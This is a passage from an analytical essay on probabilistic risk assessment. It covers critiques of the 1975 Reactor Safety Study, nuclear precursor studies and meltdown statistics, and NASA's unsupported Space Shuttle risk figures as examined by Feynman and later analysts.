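| Allowing too little for common-cause failures | Probably too low | Unknown |
| Treating fires and earthquakes as negligible | Possibly too low | Unknown |
| Assuming that radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever the existing rate | Cancer deaths possibly too low | A factor of 1.5 to 4 |
| Fitting nearly all failure data to the same type of curve | Either way | A factor of 2 or 3 at most |
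| Applying results from two plants to 98 others | Either way | Unknown |

The group's harshest criticism was of a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they move into the core. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. Each rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a trillion. If 1 percent of single failures had a cause that disabled every rod, it would be one time in a million. The team took these as its lower and upper limits and used the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

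√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The study took the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between a lower and an upper limit on the probability, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower limit was absurd because it assumed that the failures were fully independent, which nobody believed, and there was no reason to think that the true value lay at the logarithmic midpoint. An ordinary average of the same two limits would have been about 500 times higher.

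The team's upper and lower limits differed by a factor of a million, but it chose a single number between them and did not carry the range through the rest of the calculation. The final error band therefore showed none of this uncertainty. The group advised that when data are this poor, analysts should give only an upper and a lower bound and carry both through to the end.

This calculation probably had little effect on the total. Critics concentrated on it because they could prove its mathematics wrong, while most of their other disputes with the team were about judgement. The group preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, which used the scram failure at a West German reactor. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied that the shutdown system would fail about six times in 100,000 demands. That is four or five times the study's figure for the whole system, which is a serious error but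 within a factor of 5.

The team's analysis of the Browns Ferry fire had a different fault. Four relief valves stopped working five and a half hours into the fire because their shared tank of compressed air had run out. The team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter and they were more important. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same method would give a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next. More data on valve failures would not have corrected the estimate, because the model wrongly assumed that the valves failed at random.

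The choice of experts also narrowed the band. The specialists who estimated the health effects of radiation were eminent, but Lewis and colleagues found that they did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion. For cancers caused by low doses, Lewis's group thought that an upper limit of five times the study's values, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists.

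Lewis and colleagues did not object to expert judgement itself. They noted that racing odds are also subjective probabilities, yet match the results remarkably well over many races. But handicappers see many races, and nobody had comparable experience of events such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. The group wanted such guesses labelled. It also complained that the report was so obscure that outsiders could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish.

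The group was divided on whether the study's list of accident sequences was complete. No one had found a new sequence since 1975 that would double or triple the total risk, and some members thought that any still missing would raise it by a small multiple at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method on a machine this complex and be confident that the risk was far below the limit set by experience, which then consisted of a few hundred reactor-years without a core melt.

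Even so, the group called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, especially to decide which problems deserved research and inspection. The study had identified small coolant leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings.

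### The withdrawal and the industry's reply

The NRC accepted the group's findings in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress on January 18, 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). In 1975 the commission had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and announced that reactors were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It now withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

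In the statement, the commission supported wider use of PRA. It told its staff that they could still use the study's figures to compare one accident sequence or design with another, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone who compared reactors with other hazards had to state that the uncertainty was wide, and the commission would send out copies of the study only with the Lewis review attached.

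EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, published a reply prepared by the contractor Science Applications. The contractor agreed with Lewis and colleagues on most points, but disagreed about failures of the shutdown system and whether the results leaned towards pessimism. It concluded that the Reactor Safety Study could not have understated the risk by as much as a factor of 4, and had most likely overstated it by a factor of 12. Science Applications had also worked on the original study, so it had a stake in the outcome.

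But EPRI also concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. This strongly supports the group's main finding, because EPRI wanted to defend the numbers. The two sides still disagreed about the direction of the missing uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues thought the true risk could be well above or below the band. If EPRI was right that the risk was less than four times the estimate, the study's upper limit was high enough, and most of the additional uncertainty was toward lower risk. Later accidents, discussed in the next section, provide some evidence on this.

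### Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history, that PRA was dead for "two months" after the January statement. One official recalled that the statement had "a chilling effect on the staff". On March 28, 1979, a loss of feedwater shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and stuck open, and coolant escaped through it as it would through a small broken pipe. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the core melted.

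Rasmussen's team had not predicted this exact sequence, but it had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Regulators had traditionally concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's new chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was calling it important for licensing, judging new designs, and setting priorities in research and inspection.

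The accident is good evidence that the study's ranking of dangers was useful, even though its total was unreliable. The NRC could have acted on the warning about small leaks without knowing whether the chance of a meltdown was one in 4,000 or one in 100,000. Public debate was mostly about the total and the comparison with meteorites. The AEC had wanted a figure that would reassure people, but the ranking was more useful to engineers looking for weak points.

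But one accident can't validate a whole ranking. "Small leaks and operator error" would fit many possible accidents. General Electric had argued in the 1960s, without a full PRA, that regulators were neglecting small mishaps that could become serious. The ranking also had gaps, since the study gave little weight to fire and earthquakes.

The individual numbers behind a ranking can also be weak. Rasmussen's team estimated a three in 100,000 chance that workers would leave the valves on every emergency feedwater line shut after testing the pumps. In their 1974 review, the regulatory staff argued for one in 100,000, based on how the tests were done. At Three Mile Island, the valves on both emergency feedwater lines were shut when the accident began, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. This probably made little difference to the outcome, and one event at a plant with a different design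 can't show which estimate was better. But the staff had argued for the lower estimate without any count of how often workers made this mistake.

The total had some value too. By Wellock's account, the draft's figure of one in 17,000 surprised even Rasmussen and ended the easy assumption that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. Whether the evidence justified the change depends on the width of the band. The final report used a factor of 5, so even its lowest estimate was ten times the old figure. If EPRI's correction means that the factor should have been 65 in both directions, the range would run from about one in 300 to one in 1.3 million, which includes the old assumption. The upper end would be close to the limit that a few hundred reactor-years without a meltdown had already set.

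## Accidents left out of the calculation: reactor estimates against experience

Reactor cores melt too rarely to check a calculated core damage frequency against a few years of accidents, but plants report many smaller failures every year. Lewis and colleagues urged the NRC to analyse these near-misses with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, and it began doing so in 1979. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, researchers could also compare calculated frequencies with the worldwide record of meltdowns. Both kinds of evidence help to test for completeness uncertainty, which is uncertainty about accidents left out of the calculation.

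### Estimating meltdowns from near-misses

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, searched about 19,400 incident reports that American plants had filed between 1969 and 1979 for precursors, meaning events that could form an important part of a chain leading to severe core damage. They examined 529 reports closely and classified 169 as precursors.

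For each precursor, they estimated how likely core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong. If a disturbance had occurred, they calculated the chance that the remaining safety systems would fail to control it. If only a safety system had failed, they calculated the chance that an accident would begin while that system was out of service and that the backups would fail too.

Minutes of a meeting of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, ACRS (1983), include an example from the Maine Yankee plant. During a test on February 2, 1973, one valve on the emergency cooling system would not open and another opened only partway, because an ice storm had frozen their stems. No pipe had broken, so the plant did not need the valves. The analysts considered what would have happened if a small leak had begun before anyone noticed the ice. The storm had struck earlier that day, but they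 listed the outage as lasting 360 hours, probably because they generally assumed that a fault found in a test had existed for half the time between tests.

Three Mile Island scored 1, since its core really had melted. The Browns Ferry fire scored 0.39, and a 1978 instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California scored 0.25. The scores of the 52 most serious events add up to about 1.94. American plants had run for 432 reactor-years in the period, so the core damage frequency was:

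1.94 ÷ 432 = 0.0045 per reactor-year, or about one in 220

Minarick and Kukielka gave a range from 0.0017 to 0.0045. Even the lower figure was 34 times the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one in 20,000. But Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the upper figure. In a preface, the director of the centre that did the work wrote that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high, a range wide enough to include the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

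### Why the industry's figure was thirty times lower

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reanalyzed the most important events and concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues compared the two analyses in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983). They worked for the same contractor as Minarick and Kukielka, so they were not fully independent, but they criticized both analyses. For the Browns Ferry fire, the two analyses had used similar event trees with very different inputs.

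| Function needed to cool the core | Chance of losing it, precursor study | Chance of losing it, INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the reactor's pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With these inputs, the precursor study put the chance of core damage at 39 percent and INPO put it below 0.4 percent. They disagreed mainly about whether the operators could have repaired or bypassed the damaged equipment in time. No count of past failures could settle that. Basin and colleagues thought each team's judgements consistently leaned one way.

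The teams also estimated different things. Minarick and Kukielka wanted to know how dangerous the plants had been in the 1970s, while INPO took credit for repairs made since then. Minogue, the NRC's head of research, wrote in a memo, *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (1983), that INPO also counted operating time up to 1982 but no precursors from after 1979. Counting those years but not the near-misses in them lowers the estimated rate.

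Dividing the precursor estimate by 30 gives a frequency between about one meltdown in 7,000 reactor-years and one in 18,000. If that had been the true frequency in the 1970s, the chance of at least one meltdown in 432 reactor-years would have been only 2 to 6 percent. Three Mile Island is therefore some evidence against INPO's figure for the 1970s, but not against it as a forecast for the repaired plants.

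Minogue tried to reconcile the precursor estimate with the PRAs that plants had published by then, which averaged about 0.0003 per reactor-year. He wrote that the results were "not inconsistent" if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. In the original scoring, those three events made up about 85 percent of the total, and the other 49 give about 0.0007, roughly twice the PRA average. Leaving the three out is reasonable for a forecast if the repairs worked, but it also removes the best evidence of how often plants have events their analysts did not foresee.

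The industry and its regulator have continued to disagree. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) found that the industry's estimates averaged 11.8 percent of the precursor study's for that study's ten worst events, and 12.7 percent of the NRC's for ten serious safety violations since 2000. Lochbaum, an engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded that the gap had barely narrowed. But the first average includes Three Mile Island, which both sides scored at 100 percent. Without it the average is only 2 percent, so the gap shrank from a factor of about 50 to about 8, which is still large for two groups studying the same events.

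### Had the analysts missed whole kinds of accident?

Minogue thought that most precursors belonged to types of accident that PRAs already covered, even if nobody could have predicted which particular parts would fail. Rancho Seco was a possible exception, because the failed instruments led to severe overcooling of the reactor, arguably a kind of accident that PRAs had not considered. Basin and colleagues found that an unpublished PRA for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey did not include a loss of cooling flow that the plant had experienced in May 1979.

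Whether a PRA "included" an accident often depends on how broadly one describes the accident. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all the water supply to its steam generators after 12 equipment failures and an operator's mistake. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a blog post by Devanney, a fierce critic of the method, reproduces an NRC event tree for the accident. The tree reduces the 12 failures to three and omits the operator's mistake. An engineer could fairly say the tree covers the accident, but its probabilities would be right only if they allowed for every way those three failures could happen, including ways nobody had listed.

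Some omissions were deliberate. Lochbaum (2000) complained in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that plants' probabilistic risk assessments assumed perfect design and no damage from ageing, and left out the used fuel stored in pools beside the reactor. At the time, American plants were reporting hundreds of design problems a year.

The search for precursors was incomplete too. The team re-read a tenth of the reports, found four precursors it had missed, and estimated that it had caught 83 percent of the total. It had also failed to recognize an earlier event at Davis-Besse that closely resembled Three Mile Island, because the plant's report left out the important details.

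### Counting meltdowns

A simpler test is to divide the number of meltdowns by the number of years that reactors have run. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical list of accidents, so Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, used lists compiled by the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. They set out the statistics in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. They counted four core melts in power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011:

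4 ÷ 14,766 = 0.00027 per reactor-year, or about one in 3,700

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, used a different list of accidents and got a higher rate. Only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are on both lists. Rose and Sweeting add a 1967 accident in Scotland, while Raju adds two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. They also disagree about whether Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, was one accident or three.

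| List of accidents | Core melts if Fukushima counts once | Reactor-years per melt | Core melts if it counts three times | Reactor-years per melt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 3,700 | 6 | 2,500 |
| Raju | 6 | 2,500 | 8 | 1,900 |

Raju counts three meltdowns because each reactor adds its years of operation to the total, so each meltdown should count as well. Rose and Sweeting count one because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Three is the right number for the owner of one reactor, who wants to know how often a reactor melts down, but someone asking how often the world will have a nuclear disaster should count one.

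Counting the three Fukushima accidents as one event or three also changes the error band. The usual formula for the band assumes that accidents are independent, but one tsunami caused all three. With four events in total, Rose and Sweeting's 95 percent band runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. With six, it would run from about one in 1,100 to one in 6,700, but it would be narrower only because the formula treats the Fukushima accidents as independent evidence. Only the wider band includes one in 10,000, the limit the NRC has set as a goal for calculated core damage frequencies.

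Because meltdowns are rare, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, studied 216 nuclear accidents and incidents of all sizes, measured by cost. They estimated that with 388 reactors running, there is an even chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years. An earlier version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), estimated an even chance of another Fukushima in 50 years. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of the 174 accidents in that version. The small events help to estimate how often accidents happen, but estimates of the largest losses still depend heavily on one or two disasters.

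### Which calculated figures the record contradicts

Some PRAs are consistent with the record. Minogue's average from the early American studies, about one in 3,300, is close to Rose and Sweeting's worldwide rate. Figures near one in a million are much harder to defend, because at that frequency the chance of even one meltdown in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1.5 percent.

EPRI's contractor concluded that the 1975 study most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, which implies one meltdown in 240,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2011 American plants had run for 3,731 reactor-years, with one meltdown in a commercial reactor of the kind the study covered. The chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 17 percent if the study's estimate was right, and less than 2 percent if the contractor's was. This is evidence that the study did not greatly exaggerate the risk, but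 one accident isn't enough to tell whether its estimate was about right or several times too low.

Raju mainly criticized the estimates for newer reactors. The French company Areva calculated a core damage frequency of 7.08 in 10 million for its EPR, and the estimate for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India was one in 10 million. Raju used Bayesian statistics to calculate that the chance of the true frequency being as low as one in 10 million was about four in a trillion trillion. That number is also falsely precise, because the chance that one of Raju's assumptions is wrong must be far larger.

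The more serious objection is that none of the meltdowns happened in these new designs. Raju answers that the result holds even if reactors have become exponentially safer over time. His answer covers steady improvement, but a new design could also be much safer than its predecessors in one step. The old accidents are a reason to doubt Areva's figure, especially its two decimal places, but they don't show what the right figure is.

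### Can the industry set old accidents aside?

Defenders of PRA object that the worldwide count mixes different kinds of reactors and regulators. Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor under Soviet regulators, so its explosion is little evidence about a plant in Pennsylvania. That is a fair point about any single plant, but it doesn't explain the overall rate. The United States alone has had one meltdown in 3,731 reactor-years, almost exactly Rose and Sweeting's worldwide figure, though the uncertainty range for a rate based on one event is extremely wide.

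Defenders also point out that the industry changes after each accident. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants got full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Some experts conclude that the risk is unknowable, because the industry is never the same from one accident to the next. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same problem, since drivers and companies also learn from their accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses.

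There is some evidence that the nuclear industry has learned from experience. Wheatley and colleagues found that costly accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, and that the rate has since been roughly stable. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of all known incidents in Sovacool's data fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, but the Guardian's list showed no clear improvement after the first 500 reactor-years. A fall in small incidents also does not necessarily mean that meltdowns have become less frequent. Reporting is uneven too. Sovacool's list has 54 American events, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more accidents or better records.

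The sociologist John Downer objects to how the nuclear industry and its supporters explain each disaster. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) asks why people still trusted calculated accident risks after the meltdowns, as they had after earlier ones. He observes that people expect an airliner to crash occasionally, but nobody expects any nuclear plant to melt down. In a related paper, Downer argues that the usual accounts of Fukushima protect the wider industry's credibility, though he attributes this to real ambiguity in the evidence as well as to deception.

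Analysts might exclude Chernobyl because of its design, Three Mile Island because of later repairs and Fukushima because of its location. Each excuse may be true, but accepting them all makes the calculated frequency untestable, because no accident can ever count against it. Minogue's removal of the three worst precursors was an early example of such exclusions.

Downer's argument does not show that repairs are useless. A repair should make particular kinds of near-miss rarer, and people can check whether it does. Minogue reported a preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 of 0.00025 per reactor-year, about a tenth of the midpoint of the revised estimate for the 1970s, but warned against relying on so little data. Analysts could help by saying in advance which accidents would count against their figures.

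### The flood at Fukushima

Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, as Raju notes, and the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them. Common-cause failures had been a familiar problem for decades, but an analyst could have allowed for shared manufacturing defects and maintenance errors and still left out tsunamis.

The PRA methods of the time could have included the disaster. An event tree can start with a wave as easily as with a broken pipe, and a fault tree can trace the loss of every generator to the same flood. Engineers also had warnings from smaller incidents. Devanney lists five American plants where flooding knocked out redundant pumps between 1982 and 1985, including Indian Point in New York, which lost all its emergency cooling-water pumps because they stood in the same space. So engineers could have imagined this kind of failure, unlike the ones that concern Wortman and Kee.

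PRA specialists say the method was sound and blame the narrow scope of many studies, which covered only faults inside the plant or only normal operation. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not excuse anyone who presented such a study's result as the plant's whole risk.

Estimating how often such a wave would come was harder, because records of extreme tsunamis are sparse. Suppose a wave that floods every generator and leads to a meltdown comes once in 1,000 years. The core damage frequency is then at least one in 1,000 per year, however reliable the generators are, and adding more of them at the same height would not lower that minimum. If the wave comes once in 100,000 years, its contribution is a hundred times smaller. Analysts who included the tsunami would have had to choose between such figures on weak evidence, but they would at least have seen that the generators'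 height mattered more than their number. They would also have needed to assess the whole site, because a frequency per reactor does not show that one wave can melt three cores.

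## Figures without evidence: NASA and the Space Shuttle

NASA, the American space agency, mostly gave up numerical risk estimates during the Apollo moon programme and relied on lists of possible failures instead. By the mid-1980s its managers nevertheless put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000, with no analysis to support the figure. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Everyone aboard died on two of those flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

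### Why NASA stopped calculating

NASA accepted at the start of Apollo that risk estimates could help it choose between designs. One analysis then put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", according to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a 2021 paper from a NASA research centre. NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo's head of reliability and safety decided that "Statistics don't count for anything". Jones takes these quotations from Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle*, an article on how politics and engineering culture shaped NASA's approach to risk.

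The estimate was almost certainly wrong. Apollo landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability of at least six landings would have been about one in ten million. Jones gives much of the credit to engineers who knew the danger and worked extraordinarily hard to reduce it. Their effort may explain part of the gap between the estimate and the record, but probably not all of it.

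Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, offer a simpler explanation. The analysts allowed for uncertainty by using a cautious failure rate for each subsystem instead of an average one, and the caution compounded across subsystems. If a mission needs 30 subsystems to work and each works 99 percent of the time, the mission succeeds about 74 percent of the time. An analyst who cautiously assumes 90 percent for each subsystem gets about a 4 percent chance of success.

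So NASA had good reason to reject the estimate. But it should have put best estimates into the same model and shown a range for each, instead of abandoning the method too.

NASA used failure modes and effects analysis instead. Engineers went through the Shuttle part by part, recording how each could fail and the worst possible result. They marked a part "Criticality 1" if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and "1R" if its one backup would also have to fail. Single-point failures that they couldn't design out went on a Critical Items List. The list had 2,369 entries before the Challenger accident and grew to 4,686 when NASA and its contractors reviewed it afterward.

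This work was useful, and it is also the first step of a PRA, but the list did not show how likely each failure was. A part that failed once in 100 flights could carry the same label as one that failed once in ten million. A Criticality 1 part that almost never fails may also be less dangerous than a set of unreliable backups that tend to fail together. Later studies found that parts rated below Criticality 1 could account for as much as 30 percent of the risk of losing a Shuttle. They also found that backups could add danger, since each extra auxiliary power unit could leak hydrazine, which can burn or explode.

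### Where one in 100,000 came from

NASA could not entirely avoid estimating probabilities, because it planned to launch spacecraft powered by plutonium, and the White House wanted to know the odds of a nuclear accident before approving such a launch. By Jones's account, the first such study found that the greatest danger came from the solid-fuel rocket boosters, a type of rocket with a launch failure rate of about one in 40. NASA instead made an "engineering judgment" and assumed a rate of one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000.

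The Air Force reviewed the study and objected that its authors had collected failure data but disregarded it and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction". From the boosters' record, the Air Force estimated about one failure in a hundred. Soon after the Challenger accident, The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster* reported that Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, had written to NASA about a 1983 Air Force report and asked for the assumptions behind NASA's own estimate.

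An internal safety analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center estimated the probability of a booster failure at one in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that NASA required outside analysts to use its experts' opinions as data, and that the experts supplied this booster figure without any formal analysis of the system. Using inputs like this, early studies estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in several thousand per flight.

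The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports that NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional hearing in March 1986 that the risk figure of one in 100,000 was a "design objective", which NASA had reached by engineering judgement, not calculation. He also said that the Apollo estimates had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

The federal panel that reviewed nuclear launches had been disputing the figure with NASA for some time before the accident. Its analysts had used 1,903 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets to estimate the risk at one in 1,000. That was ten times lower than the Air Force's estimate, but the panel's Pentagon member testified that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" any further. Silveira replied that the old record ignored advances in rocket design and the larger safety margins on rockets that carry people.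 This was a reasonable argument for some improvement on the record, but it doesn't explain an improvement by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

A design objective is what engineers hope to achieve, not an estimate of what they have achieved. Jones quotes a retired NASA official who said that some people at the agency came to "confuse desire with reality" and judged the risk to be whatever they thought acceptable. The figures are also inconsistent, which suggests that nobody derived them. Managers put the risk at one in 100,000 for both the main engines and the whole Shuttle, and the Johnson analysis gave the same figure for a booster failure. If the engines and boosters each carried that risk, the risk for the whole vehicle had to be at least twice as high.

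### Feynman's test

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* as an appendix to its 1986 report. Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from management. Feynman pointed out that management's figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

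Feynman compared NASA's estimate with the record of earlier rocket boosters, compiled by the range safety official. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Many of those failures came in the first few flights of new designs, so Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure per flight.

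NASA had answered that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The agency refused to estimate reliability from history, but then cited its history of successful missions to defend its confidence.

The Shuttle's flight record allows a rough check of these estimates. One of the 270 boosters used on its 135 flights failed catastrophically. If the true failure rate had been one in 100, the chance of one failure or none would have been about 25 percent. If it had been one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 24 percent. The record is therefore consistent with both Feynman's figure and the nuclear panel's, although NASA redesigned the boosters' joints after the accident, so the rate may have changed. At one in 100,000,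 the chance of at least one failure would have been about 0.3 percent.

For the main engines, Feynman found four different estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

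Rocketdyne's own engineers gave estimates of engine failure much closer to the managers' than to the consultant's. Their estimates don't quite fit the split between realistic engineers and deluded managers that accounts of the accident often describe. The engineers may have been sincere, since the people who build a machine may know the most about how they have fixed its faults.

Feynman made a separate estimate from the test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in all and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so they were becoming rarer. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, which gave:

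500 ÷ 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

There were three engines, but the crew could survive some failures, so Feynman took one in 500 as the lowest defensible estimate of the risk from the engines as a whole. Known but unsolved problems would add to that risk. The weak point is the guess of one surprise, but anyone who disagrees can substitute another number and quickly redo the calculation, which nobody could do with the figure of one in 100,000.

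Feynman concluded only that the risk for the Shuttle as a whole was "of the order of a percent", and said it was difficult to be more accurate.

### Safety margins that shrank

Much of the appendix is about safety margins, which NASA's engineers trusted more than probabilities. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. On several flights hot gas had leaked past the rings or eroded them, which the designers had never intended. On one flight the erosion was a third of the ring's radius deep. In a test, a ring had not failed until engineers cut it a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

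Feynman objected that a safety factor is meant to cover unexpected loads and flaws. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal traffic, the design has failed. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three, and nobody knows how deep the next crack will go.

Officials also had a mathematical model in which the depth of erosion varied with heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent obtained by fitting a line to data on a similar material. The data points differed from the line by up to a factor of two, so twice the predicted erosion was quite possible from that cause alone. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes that formed in the putty around the joint. A ring could also fail with little or no erosion. Feynman thought the main fault lay in "believing the answer" the model gave.

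NASA had reduced the safety margin on the engines' turbine blades in smaller steps. It began with a rule from civil aviation that required two sample engines to run without a failure for twice the time being certified. Because crews kept replacing engine parts, NASA began applying the rule to components instead of whole engines. Inspectors then found cracks in a set of blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, although the original rule would have implied a limit below 690.

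Defenders of the 1,375-second limit called it cautious because it was less than half the 3,800 seconds that one turbine had run without cracks. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that this definition might be safe in practice if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. A new blade design also seemed to have stopped the cracking.

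Feynman attributed the pressure to the launch schedule. Engineers could not meet the original criteria in time, so NASA altered them, "often with apparently logical arguments". The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones summarizes, found that managers had followed the rules before Challenger, though she had at first assumed they broke them. They had accepted the O-ring damage through the standard procedure, one flight at a time, until it seemed normal. If Vaughan is right, replacing dishonest managers with honest ones would not have been enough to prevent the accident.

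### Would a proper analysis have helped?

Jones argues that abandoning PRA was the fundamental cause of both accidents, because NASA never realized how dangerous its Shuttle design was. For example, the crew sat beside the fuel tank and boosters instead of above them, and had no means of escape. Jones's claim is too strong, because Congress and the White House wanted a cheap vehicle, and NASA might have made the same choices even if it had known the risk.

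*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates what a PRA would have found just before Challenger's last flight. It takes a later model of the Shuttle's risks and removes what engineers had learned from the two accidents. It puts the actual risk near one in ten, about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. A PRA would therefore have given roughly one in 50, which seriously underestimates the risk but is still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

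Analysts could have done better by using near-misses, as the nuclear regulator was doing in its precursor studies. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that Kaplan, who had helped write the standard definition of risk, later showed that analysts could have inferred a much higher chance of failure from the Shuttle's near-misses before 1986.

### The estimates after Challenger

NASA returned to PRA slowly. Some managers thought the money would be better spent on strengthening the Shuttle, and many distrusted any probability that rested partly on judgement. Pilot studies helped change their minds, as did the launch of the Galileo probe to Jupiter, which also carried plutonium.

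| Estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| Wiggins analysis, before Challenger | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax analysis, before Challenger | 1 in 35 |
| Galileo study, accident or abort during ascent | 1 in 78 (median) |
| PRA of 1995 | 1 in 131 (range 1 in 76 to 1 in 230) |
| PRA of 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full-scope PRA, after Columbia | 1 in 90 to 1 in 161 |
| Losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

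Most of these figures come from a chart by Benjamin and colleagues, which labels the 1995 study "1985", apparently by mistake. All the estimates made after Challenger are compatible with the record. Even if the risk was one in 234 per flight, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights was about 11 percent. If the risk was one in 100,000, that chance was about one in a million.

The 1998 estimate was the most optimistic of the later ones, but late that year NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank. More pieces of foam began to break off and hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. Benjamin and colleagues report a later estimate that these extra strikes raised the total risk by about 80 percent. In 2003 a piece of foam broke open the leading edge of Columbia's wing during launch, and the orbiter disintegrated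 during reentry.

The analysts had partly foreseen this danger. A study in the early 1990s of the tiles that protected the orbiter's underside found that tile failure contributed about a tenth of the total risk, and that 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of that share. Only two tiles had failed in flight by then, one of them because it was hit by debris, probably insulation from the tank. In 2001, Paté-Cornell and Dillon used foam hitting the tiles as their example of a danger that crosses organizational lines, since one NASA centre managed the tank and another the tiles. Foam from the tank also caused Columbia's fatal damage, though it hit a carbon panel rather than a tile.

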